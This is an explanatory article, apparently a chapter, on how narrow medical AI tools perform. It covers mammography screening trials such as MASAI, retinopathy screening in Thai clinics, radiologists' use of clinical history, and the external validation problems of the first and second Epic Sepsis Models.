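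Transfer between sites now looks much better in at least one field, mammography. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a 2026 study, three commercial classifiers had AUROCs between 0.921 and 0.928 on data from Norway's breast screening programme. A classifier trained on the programme's own images reached 0.925, and it should have had an advantage if local differences mattered much. *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations, cites a commercial model that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists across nine datasets without access to the women's earlier mammograms. Mammography may not be typical, because other products transfer less well, including the AI that Harvard researchers tested at 23 hospitals.

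### Screening for eye disease in Thai clinics

A classifier can read images accurately and still fail in a clinic. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness. Thailand has about 200 retina specialists for roughly 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist, who can take ten weeks to reply. Google's classifier could return a result in under ten minutes and was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory.

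Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched nurses use the system in 11 clinics and interviewed them over eight months. The developers had trained it on high-quality images and set it to reject any below a quality threshold. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Patients whose images it rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses believed that the rejected images showed no disease, and spent time retaking or editing them. Each image also had to be uploaded, and one nurse said that a slow internet connection had limited her clinic to ten patients in two hours.

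The missing context here was about the clinic, since more information about individual patients would not have fixed the poor lighting or the slow connection. A more tolerant classifier might have graded some of the darker images, but developers could train a narrow model to do that with pictures from the clinics. The team first changed the workflow. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began to review the rejected images alongside the patient's medical records, so a blurred photograph no longer led automatically to a referral.

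When the system gave an answer, it was usually accurate. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites, in the same programme whose nurses had struggled with the classifier. For sight-threatening disease, the classifier's sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the regional retina specialists who also read each image. Specificity was nearly the same, at 95.4% for the classifier and 95.5% for the specialists.

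### The MASAI trial of mammography screening

The strongest evidence for narrow imaging tools comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard double reading or to reading supported by Transpara, a commercial classifier. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also supported the radiologists in detecting cancers on the images.

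An early safety analysis covered the first 80,033 women in the trial. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, according to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion*. Results for all participants have since been published. The detection figures in the table are from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 expert panel paper, and the others are from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

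| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% in the trial, with no sign of reduced accuracy.

Interval cancers are the hardest of these outcomes to improve by accident. They are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20% in their rate. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial met its aim. It did not establish a reduction, since the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The AI group did have fewer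 invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer larger than two centimetres (38 against 48).

The gain in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including any that would never have caused harm. With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found at a later screening round, after the two years, or possibly never. The expert panel argues that the benefit is probably real because most of the additional tumours were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Data on deaths from breast cancer would settle whether it is, but the trial's primary outcome was interval cancers.

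The panel also cites two non-randomised evaluations, in which detection rose by 17% and 18%. The software did not need a woman's history to produce any of these gains. But a radiologist still read every image in the trial's AI group, so the trial supports using a narrow tool to direct human attention and provides little evidence about one that works alone.

### What clinical history is worth to a radiologist

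*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how much context matters by varying the information given to 227 professional radiologists as they read the chest X-rays of 324 past patients at Stanford. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the clinical history, and with both. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had trained on 224,316 X-rays and used only the image.

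The patient's history should, in principle, help in reading an X-ray, because an opaque patch may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pneumonia likely, and cancer is more probable without one.

The radiologists estimated the probability that each patient had each of two broad kinds of abnormality. Five chest specialists, who saw the images and the histories, set the standard for each at 1 or 0. When the radiologists had only the X-ray, their estimates differed from the standard by an average of 0.226.

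| What the radiologist received in addition | Change in distance from the standard | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical history | −0.009 | 0.004 |
| AI predictions | +0.003 | 0.004 |
| Extra effect of having both | +0.001 | 0.005 |

The history reduced the error by 4%. For a patient who has the condition, that is like a radiologist raising the probability they give it from 77.4% to 78.3%. The gain is real but small, so a reader of chest X-rays who lacks the history does almost as well on average as one who has it. An average can hide a large benefit for a few patients, though, as it did with the urine test in the PREVENT equations, so the result does not mean that the history is dispensable in every case.

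AI predictions did not help on average, although the AI was more accurate than most of the people it was advising. Its AUROC was 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. They did not ignore it: with AI, their probabilities moved about 18% closer to its predictions. Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a model of how people update their beliefs:

ln(odds after seeing the AI) = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × ln(odds before)

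Someone who combines the AI's prediction with their own reading perfectly gives each a weight of 1 and counts only the evidence that the AI adds to their reading. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, which by itself would only have reduced the benefit. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. This made them count some of the evidence twice, which can make a decision worse. AI help improved readings when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and harmed them when it was unsure, and the two effects cancelled out.

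A perfect combination of the AI's prediction and the radiologist's would have had an AUROC of 0.88, which is 0.03 higher than the AI alone. That difference includes everything the radiologists contributed from the patient history and their own reading of the image. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without it. MASAI also used AI to allocate work, but it kept a radiologist on every case, and its design cannot separate the effects of allocation and detection support.

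Some of these results depend on the standard used. When the researchers replaced the five specialists' verdict with the average assessment of the other participants who had seen the history, the AI beat only 43% of the radiologists. The main findings on history and AI assistance held under the alternative standards.

The experiment leaves open whether a classifier could use the history itself. AI developers often lack such data because American privacy rules require someone to check the notes by hand before release. Firas Khader's group at University Hospital Aachen built a network that takes both images and clinical data, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Study supports use of transformer models to aid image interpretations*. *The initial steps of multimodal AI in radiology*, an article on a vendor's website, reports that the network's mean AUROC was 0.70 with chest X-rays alone, 0.72 with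 clinical data alone, and significantly higher with both, though it calls the improvement modest. Adding an input to a narrow model therefore captured some of the value of context, as it did for several of the risk scores.

### General models on medical images

A general model could in principle do more than an imaging classifier, because it can read the picture, the notes and earlier scans together. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a radiology model that drafts reports from all three. The developer wrote the report, so its account of the model's strengths needs independent testing. According to its survey of the field, most broad medical imaging models since 2020 handle one type of scan, overwhelmingly the chest X-ray, and their developers rarely test them on the examinations that certify radiologists.

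The newest test of the leading general models is less encouraging. In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) gave 32 real patient cases to seven frontier systems in October 2026, and a panel of nineteen physicians reviewed all 224 grades. Their main finding is that the models stop reading an image at the first abnormality, an error that radiologists also make and call satisfaction of search. A narrow classifier that gives a separate probability for each condition cannot make quite the same mistake, because it computes every probability each time.

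*ClinEdge* has clear limits. Its cases are deliberately difficult, so failures on them are weak evidence of how models perform on ordinary scans. One author works for FutrBridge, a company that keeps 28 of the cases private and invites AI developers to have their models tested on them. Most importantly, the study did not run a specialised classifier on the same images, so it cannot show whether a narrow tool would have done better.

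*CT-Bench* (2026) tested several biomedical models with multiple-choice questions about abnormalities on CT scans, where guessing would score 25%. BiomedCLIP, a model trained to match medical images with text, scored 38.1%. RadFM, a broad radiology model, scored 15.3%. These scores show that broad medical training does not guarantee competence on a specific kind of image. They are not good evidence against general models as a class, because these systems are much weaker than the frontier models in *ClinEdge*.

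### Why images suit narrow tools

A mammogram contains most of what a reader needs to screen for breast cancer, but when the image lacks the necessary information, a better reader can do little. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening images of 119 Swiss women who later developed interval cancers. The radiologists found no visible sign of cancer in 82 of them (68.9%), even in hindsight. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a 2026 study of 46 interval cancers after three-dimensional mammography, found no visible sign in 41%. The AI in that study marked the right place in 35% of all the cases and the wrong place in 24%.

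The Norwegian researchers suggest that the commercial classifiers there may be close to the limit of what the image can reveal, because products from different companies all reach almost the same AUROC. If so, a general model that read only the mammogram could do little better. It could gain from other information, such as earlier images or family history, but a narrow model could use those inputs too.

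On a ward, a sepsis model has to infer an infection from vital signs and blood tests that many other illnesses also disturb, as leukaemia did in a patient of the nurse Melissa Beebe. No single measurement shows the infection the way an image shows a tumour.

Breast cancer screening also has more reliable labels than chest X-rays. When a radiologist suspects breast cancer, a pathologist can examine the tissue, and most cancers that screening missed eventually cause symptoms. Agarwal and colleagues point out that most chest conditions have no definitive test, and the label in Zech's data could be a radiologist's passing mention of pneumonia. These weaker labels probably help explain why the best-known shortcut failures come from chest X-rays. Sepsis has no single confirming test either, and Epic's first sepsis model learned from billing codes.

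Timing also favours screening, because a woman usually has her mammogram before anyone suspects cancer, so the image contains no trace of a doctor's suspicion or treatment. Ward records contain many such traces, including blood cultures and antibiotics. X-rays can contain them too, as when a chest tube is visible. In screening, a radiologist also reads each image, so the software's advice reaches someone who is already making the decision, whereas a ward alert interrupts a nurse or doctor who is busy with something else.

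## The first Epic Sepsis Model and its external validation

Sepsis contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* puts the number of adult hospital stays involving sepsis at about 1.7 million a year in the United States and cites evidence that mortality is 4% higher for each hour of delay in treatment.

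Karandeep Singh of Michigan Medicine told the University of Michigan that doctors can be certain of sepsis after the fact but often cannot recognize it while it is happening. Federal agencies also judge hospitals on sepsis, which gives hospitals a reason beyond patient care to detect it. A program can check every patient on every ward around the clock, which no doctor could do.

### How version 1 works

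Epic built version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model on more than 400,000 patient encounters recorded at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company released it in 2018, though the University of Colorado's health system had a licence a year earlier. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) lists its inputs as demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures.

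The model is a penalised logistic regression. It has the same form as the regressions behind simple risk scores, with one weight per input, but the fitting procedure minimises a slightly different quantity:

total = loss over all patients + λ × (size of the weights)

The model minimises the same loss as imaging classifiers, and its designers choose λ, the strength of the penalty on the weights. A large λ pushes the weights towards zero, so an input keeps a substantial weight only if it improves the predictions a good deal. The penalty protects against coincidences in the training data, but not against cues that are reliable there and useless at the bedside.

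Every hospital received the same fixed weights. The software gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and, at most of the sites researchers have studied, recalculates it every 15 or 20 minutes. The hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8. Bennett and colleagues describe the score as the estimated probability of sepsis, so a threshold of 6 would alert staff to patients with an estimated risk as low as 6%.

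Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its documentation for customers. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, most of them without any published test on patients like theirs. In an early exception, Bennett and colleagues, one of whom worked for Epic, examined 8,206 stays in five Colorado hospitals and found an AUROC of 0.73, against 0.62 for the early warning score that the hospitals already used. At a threshold of 5, the model had a sensitivity of 66% and a PPV of 44%. But patients reached that threshold a median of seven hours after their first blood draw for a lactate test, which doctors order when they suspect sepsis. Bennett and colleagues thought the delay might be partly because the model did not run in the emergency departments.

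### The Michigan validation

Singh's team published its evaluation in 2021. It covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. The team counted a patient as having sepsis if the record met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if it contained a billing code for sepsis together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours. By that definition 2,552 stays involved sepsis. With the threshold at 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of those with sepsis. The rest of the two-by-two table follows by subtraction:

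| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

In external validation, the first Epic Sepsis Model had a sensitivity of 33% (843/2,552), a specificity of 83% (29,775/35,903) and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 12% (843/6,971). Staff would have to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Flagging the same number of patients at random would have caught 18% of the cases, with a PPV of 6.6%, so the model caught a little less than twice as many cases as random flagging would have. Its AUROC was 0.63, and its calibration was poor.

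Michigan's PPV of 12% is much lower than Colorado's 44%, but a good part of the gap comes from the difference in sepsis rates. Sepsis occurred in 18% of stays in Colorado, by a definition based on billing codes, and in 7% at Michigan. With Colorado's sensitivity, its specificity of about 81% (from the published figures) and Michigan's sepsis rate, the PPV would be about 20%. Only the remaining drop, from 20% to 12%, comes from the model being worse at separating patients with sepsis from those without it at Michigan.

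Of the 843 septic patients whom the model flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. Counting flagged patients who did not have sepsis, the model flagged 38 patients for each one whose treatment was late. Healthcare Innovation reports that about 60% of the 1,709 septic patients whom the model missed also got their antibiotics in time. These figures imply that the model flagged about 39% of the septic patients whom doctors treated promptly, but only about 21% of those whom they treated late, who most needed a warning.

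### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the study. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company's statement that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to flag more possible cases. Epic said that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses, and that each hospital should tune the model before using it. It also said the model would probably have caught 183 patients who might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

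A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have lowered a sensitivity that was already only 33%, and it would not have changed the AUROC. The threshold of 6 was also within the range that Epic recommended. Identifying the 183 patients was a real benefit, but it took 6,971 flags.

Epic also cited a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked its system to a 4% reduction in sepsis mortality. A later study from the same health system, *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool* (Cull, Brevetta and colleagues, 2023), found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after staff began screening with the score. It compared a single centre before and after the change, so other improvements over the same period could have contributed, and the investigators call the study hypothesis generating.

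Singh said that he and Epic differed over what sepsis is and when it begins. He did not accuse Epic of miscalculating, but he considered its billing-code definition imprecise and of little clinical meaning. If the definitions did differ in this way, AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.63 could both be correct, because they would measure how well the model predicts different outcomes.

### Antibiotics among the inputs

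Critics suspected that some of the model's apparent accuracy came from doctors' own judgment, a problem researchers call label leakage. The model's inputs include medications such as antibiotics. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and the doctor then gets an alert for a condition they already suspect.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They recorded when staff first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, and took the earliest order as the moment a clinician recognised the problem. In 85% of the sepsis cases, that moment came before the patient met the formal criteria. They then calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time cutting off the scores at a different point.

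| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 5% of the patients had sepsis, so flagging them at random would also give a PPV of about 5%. The AUROC of 0.87 is above the top of the range Epic reported. The model therefore recognised sepsis well at Michigan after the staff had recognised it.

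Part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 occurs because the record holds less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. To separate this effect from the leak, Kamran and colleagues built a simple regression that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but none of the clinicians' orders. Its performance also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model lost 0.15 and the regression lost 0.09, so the leak would account for roughly 0.06. At every level of available data, Epic's model also did worse on predictions made before treatment than on those made before patients met the sepsis criteria, although the gap narrowed as the number of orders rose.

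Kamran and colleagues gave each stay the highest score it reached in the period they were counting, which probably exaggerates the highest and lowest AUROCs. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of five hours into the stay, so their early period was short. Patients without sepsis for whom nobody ordered anything had scores until discharge, and so more chances to reach a high one. This may be why one AUROC was below 0.5. The same effect inflates the 0.87, since patients with sepsis stayed about three times as long.

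Antibiotic orders may not be the main way clinicians' suspicion gets into the scores, either. When Kamran and colleagues used only the scores from before one kind of order at a time, the AUROC fell most for blood cultures, to 0.53, and hardly at all for fluids, to 0.61. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, suspected more generally that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Epic replied in that article that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings with other workflows and published on its benefits to patients.

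The model relied on something it should not have used, namely what the doctor already thought, so this is not a case of missing context in the usual sense. A narrow remedy is enough: drop the inputs that record clinicians' decisions, or train only on data from before treatment. As with the asthma pattern, a broader model would only pick up more traces of the doctor's thinking, such as a note recording a suspicion of sepsis.

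### Billing codes as labels

The labels are a separate problem. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so a sepsis code partly reflects local habits, and a case that nobody recognised may never receive one. The evidence that the labels caused the poor results is weaker than it is for the leak.

The mismatch between billing codes and clinical definitions doesn't seem to fully explain the model's errors, because the model didn't consistently do well against the codes and badly against the definitions. Against billing codes in Colorado, its AUROC was 0.73, which was better than Michigan's 0.63 but still below Epic's range. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported that the model had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 against Sepsis-3 at four health systems. So a regression trained on billing codes could rank patients well by a clinical definition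 in some places but not others. None of these studies refitted the regression to a better label while keeping everything else the same, as Obermeyer's team did with the score that predicted cost, so it is unknown how much of the error came from the labels.

Sepsis-3 is an imperfect replacement too. The study *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres written descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that perfectly predicted when patients would meet that definition, with a few hours' notice, could still alert clinicians too late to help.

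### Nine hospitals, one set of weights

The remaining possible explanation is that weights fitted to three health systems do not suit others. In 2023 Patrick Lyons and colleagues published a comparison of nine hospitals in one network, based on more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. They later gave the figures for each hospital to Patel and colleagues, who published them in a meta-analysis.

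| Hospital | Encounters | Sepsis rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |

The model was barely better than chance at the two hospitals with the most sepsis, and it did worse at hospitals where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. According to the University of Michigan, Lyons and colleagues suggested that sepsis may be hard to tell apart from the other signs and symptoms of very sick patients.

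This is the best evidence that version 1 lacked context about the patient. The hospitals ran identical software on different kinds of patients, so the fault is unlikely to lie in the weights alone. The explanation also has a plausible mechanism, because a plain regression adds up its inputs. Suppose that an abnormal white-cell count adds 0.8 to the log-odds of sepsis and a cancer diagnosis adds 0.5. A patient with leukaemia and an abnormal count then gets 1.3 in total, which multiplies the odds by about 3.7. An oncology nurse such as Melissa Beebe would attribute the count to the leukaemia. The regression can raise or lower the risk of all cancer patients together, but it cannot give their blood counts less weight unless the designers add a term for that combination. Epic has not published the formula, so outsiders cannot check whether it has any such terms.

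Even on this account, the fact was in the chart and existing illnesses were among the inputs, but the model did not capture how one fact changes the meaning of another. Designers can supply some of that within a narrow model by adding combination terms or by using decision trees, as version 2 does. McCarthy's question is whether they could ever supply enough of it for patients with five illnesses. The data from the nine hospitals do not settle this, because nobody tried a richer model on the same patients.

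The same pattern also has ordinary explanations. The AUROC depends on how different patients with sepsis are from those without it. In a hospital full of people with minor complaints, most patients without sepsis look healthy and are easy to rank below a septic patient. In a cancer centre, the patients without sepsis have fevers and failing organs too. The AUROC would fall there even for a model that made the best possible use of every relevant fact, and quite possibly for a doctor.

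The link with the sepsis rate also depends largely on hospitals A and B. The correlation between sepsis rate and AUROC is about −0.8 across all nine hospitals, but about −0.2 without those two. The model did worse at hospital H, which had an average sepsis rate, than at hospital E, which had a higher one. The study period also includes the pandemic, which may have affected the hospitals unevenly. Above all, Lyons's team compared hospitals, whereas a direct test would compare the model's accuracy for patients with and without cancer in the same hospital.

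The model's weights stayed fixed while the pandemic quickly changed the mix of patients in hospital. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% in the three weeks before a health system's first COVID-19 case to 21% in the three weeks after it. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The study did not measure accuracy, but Kamran and colleagues cite work in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19. If that is right, a hospital could have prevented much of the increase in alerts by raising its alert threshold.

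### A low-risk setting

Lyons and colleagues concluded that sepsis models may be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested version 1 in a roughly similar setting, two county emergency departments in Houston where 3.7% of 145,885 encounters in 2023 involved sepsis. The health system had switched the model on in December 2022, a year and a half after the Michigan results came out.

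Over the whole hospital stay, the alert appeared for 41% of patients with sepsis, and 31% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Both figures are better than Michigan's. But Epic recommended judging the alert on the six hours after it fires, and only 550 of the 5,433 sepsis cases, about 10%, began in that time. The median lead time was zero minutes, and half of the alerts for septic patients came after sepsis had begun.

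Ostermayer and colleagues attribute part of the poor performance to their patients, most of whom were Hispanic or Black and on low incomes, unlike the patients on whom Epic had built the model. They did not test this or report accuracy by race, and sepsis rates in their data did not differ significantly between racial groups. The workflow may explain some of the late alerts, because the pop-up appears only when a clinician opens the patient's chart. The score's use of clinicians' orders could also delay the alert, since a score that rises when a doctor orders antibiotics will tend to cross the threshold at about that time. The alert was also live throughout, and may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the definition of sepsis requires, which would make it look more accurate than it was.

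### Epic's tools taken together

Patel and colleagues pooled the 22 external validation studies of Epic's predictive tools that met their criteria. The combined AUROC for version 1 of the sepsis model was 0.65, and its 95% confidence interval, 0.61 to 0.70, does not overlap Epic's range.

| Epic tool | What it predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled external AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | Transfer to intensive care or death | 0.80 | 0.79 |
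| Sepsis Model, version 1 | Sepsis | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned Readmission Model | Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-Life Care Index | Death, usually within a year | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Risk of Patient No-Show | Missed appointment | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The pooled figure for sepsis, 0.65, combines only three studies. Lyons's team supplied nine of the eleven sites, and the other two are both Michigan Medicine, in overlapping periods. The figure excludes the Colorado and Houston results. An estimated 99.7% of the variation between sites reflects real differences rather than chance, so 0.65 is a poor forecast for any particular hospital. Few of the 22 studies reported calibration. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

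The other tools make it hard to generalize about narrow models. The Deterioration Index did about as well in outside hospitals as Epic had reported, on more than half a million patients. It may help that medical records clearly show when a patient died or was transferred to intensive care, whereas whether a patient had sepsis depends on the definition used. But a clear outcome is not enough, since the End-of-Life Care Index, which predicts death, still dropped from 0.89 to 0.76.

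Two of the three studies of that index covered only patients with cancer and found AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.73. The third covered 215,731 older people in the general population and found an AUROC of 0.82. Patients who are all seriously ill are harder to rank by risk than a mixed group, which may also explain the weaker results at the hospitals with the sickest patients in Lyons's study.

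## The second Epic Sepsis Model, retrained at each hospital

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022, and by August 2025 it was running in 731 hospitals belonging to 95 organisations. It is as narrow as version 1, turning a fixed list of inputs into the same kind of score. The redesign addressed most of the faults critics had found in version 1, including its billing-code label, leaky inputs and fixed weights, so version 2 is a good test of the view that narrow tools fail for ordinary engineering reasons.

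### What Epic changed

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Penalised logistic regression | Gradient-boosted decision trees |
| Label in training | Billing codes for sepsis | Sepsis-3 |
| Inputs | Demographics, illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications, procedures | 66 inputs out of 900 candidates, including nursing assessments and past use of care |
| Weights | The same at every hospital | Each hospital can retrain them on its own records |

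A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. Gradient boosting fits one small tree, then a second that corrects as much as it can of the first one's error, then a third, and so on. The prediction is the sum of their numbers:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b0 + t1(x) + t2(x) + ...

Here p is the estimated probability of sepsis, x is the model's data on the patient, and each t is one tree's output for that patient. Unlike a plain regression, a tree can check first for an abnormal white-cell count and then for leukaemia, adding 0.8 for an abnormal count if the patient doesn't have leukaemia but only 0.1 if they do. A boosted model can learn this if its training records include enough leukaemia patients with and without sepsis.

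It is less clear how the inputs changed. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* gives the use of antibiotics as an input as a possible reason for version 1's poor results, and says that version 2 addressed such concerns. But *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists medications given to the patient among version 2's input types.

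Mass General Brigham, a health system around Boston with nine acute care hospitals, retrained the model on its own data. Epic fixed the form of the model, the list of inputs and the settings that control the training. The health system's staff matched each input to the corresponding field in their records, trained the model on about 250,000 adult encounters from the first five months of 2023, and made no changes after that. The model scored patients from March to August 2024, but clinicians did not see the scores.

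### Results at four health systems

The largest test of version 2 covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which retrained the model before switching it on. Several of its researchers, including Karandeep Singh and Patrick Lyons, had worked on the critical studies of version 1. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases by the Sepsis-3 definition, then compared the other measures.

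| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | One tertiary centre | One tertiary centre | Six academic and community hospitals | One safety-net hospital |
| Sepsis rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
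| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Tertiary centres take the most complicated cases from other hospitals, and safety-net hospitals treat patients whether or not they can pay.

Version 1 ran silently on the same patients. Across sites, its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its PPV at 60% sensitivity ranged from 7% to 14%. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold, and the AUROC gap between the best and worst sites shrank from 0.19 to 0.10. The changes clearly worked, at least for ranking patients.

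At Michigan, version 2 has the same specificity as version 1 had in the original study there and catches almost twice the share of sepsis cases. Its PPV is only one point higher, largely because sepsis was rarer in the new data. At the old study's sepsis rate of 6.6%, version 2's sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 20%. The comparison is rough, since the two studies defined sepsis differently and only the newer one included emergency patients who went home the same day.

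Even after retraining, the same score meant different things at different hospitals. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases at Michigan, but Emory needed a threshold of 37 to catch the same share. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more than 40% of its cases, so each hospital has to choose its own threshold by testing the model on its own patients. The researchers who studied the four systems say that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without such a test, citing a 2025 study by Nong and colleagues.

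The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the score during a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count has come back, because early scores vary too much. The researchers excluded anyone who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a blood count, which removed 9.8% of the sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity to about 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan. Some of these patients probably needed no alert, because the Sepsis-3 criteria depend on staff having ordered cultures and antibiotics. But the size of the group depends on how fast a hospital can draw blood and run the test, which retraining the model doesn't change.

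Version 2 was live during the study, so its alerts may have prompted some of the orders that count towards the definition of sepsis, as version 1's may have done in Houston. This could have raised version 2's measured accuracy but not version 1's, because version 1 ran silently this time. The effect is unlikely to be large, because the sepsis rate at each site stayed close to its earlier level after the switch, and the silent test at Mass General Brigham produced an AUROC of 0.89, well inside the range of the live results.

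### How much the local data contributed

Because the label, inputs, form of the model and weights all changed at once, the comparison with version 1 cannot show which change mattered. All four systems had retrained the model, so their results don't show how it performs without local data either.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the version that Epic ships, without any retraining. It ran silently at three hospitals of the Tufts Medicine system, also near Boston, during 31,951 emergency visits and hospital stays in the late summer and autumn of 2024. Its AUROC was 0.86. At a threshold of 25, Epic's recommended starting point, its sensitivity was 62% and its PPV was 14.5%.

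An AUROC of 0.86 is in the middle of the range that the retrained models reached elsewhere. This suggests that most of the improvement over version 1 came from changes that every customer received, and that retraining at each hospital added less. The comparison is only suggestive, because the Tufts patients were different and Tuttle and colleagues counted scores slightly differently. They expect that retraining would have improved their results. None of these studies ran the shipped and retrained versions on the same patients, which would answer the question directly.

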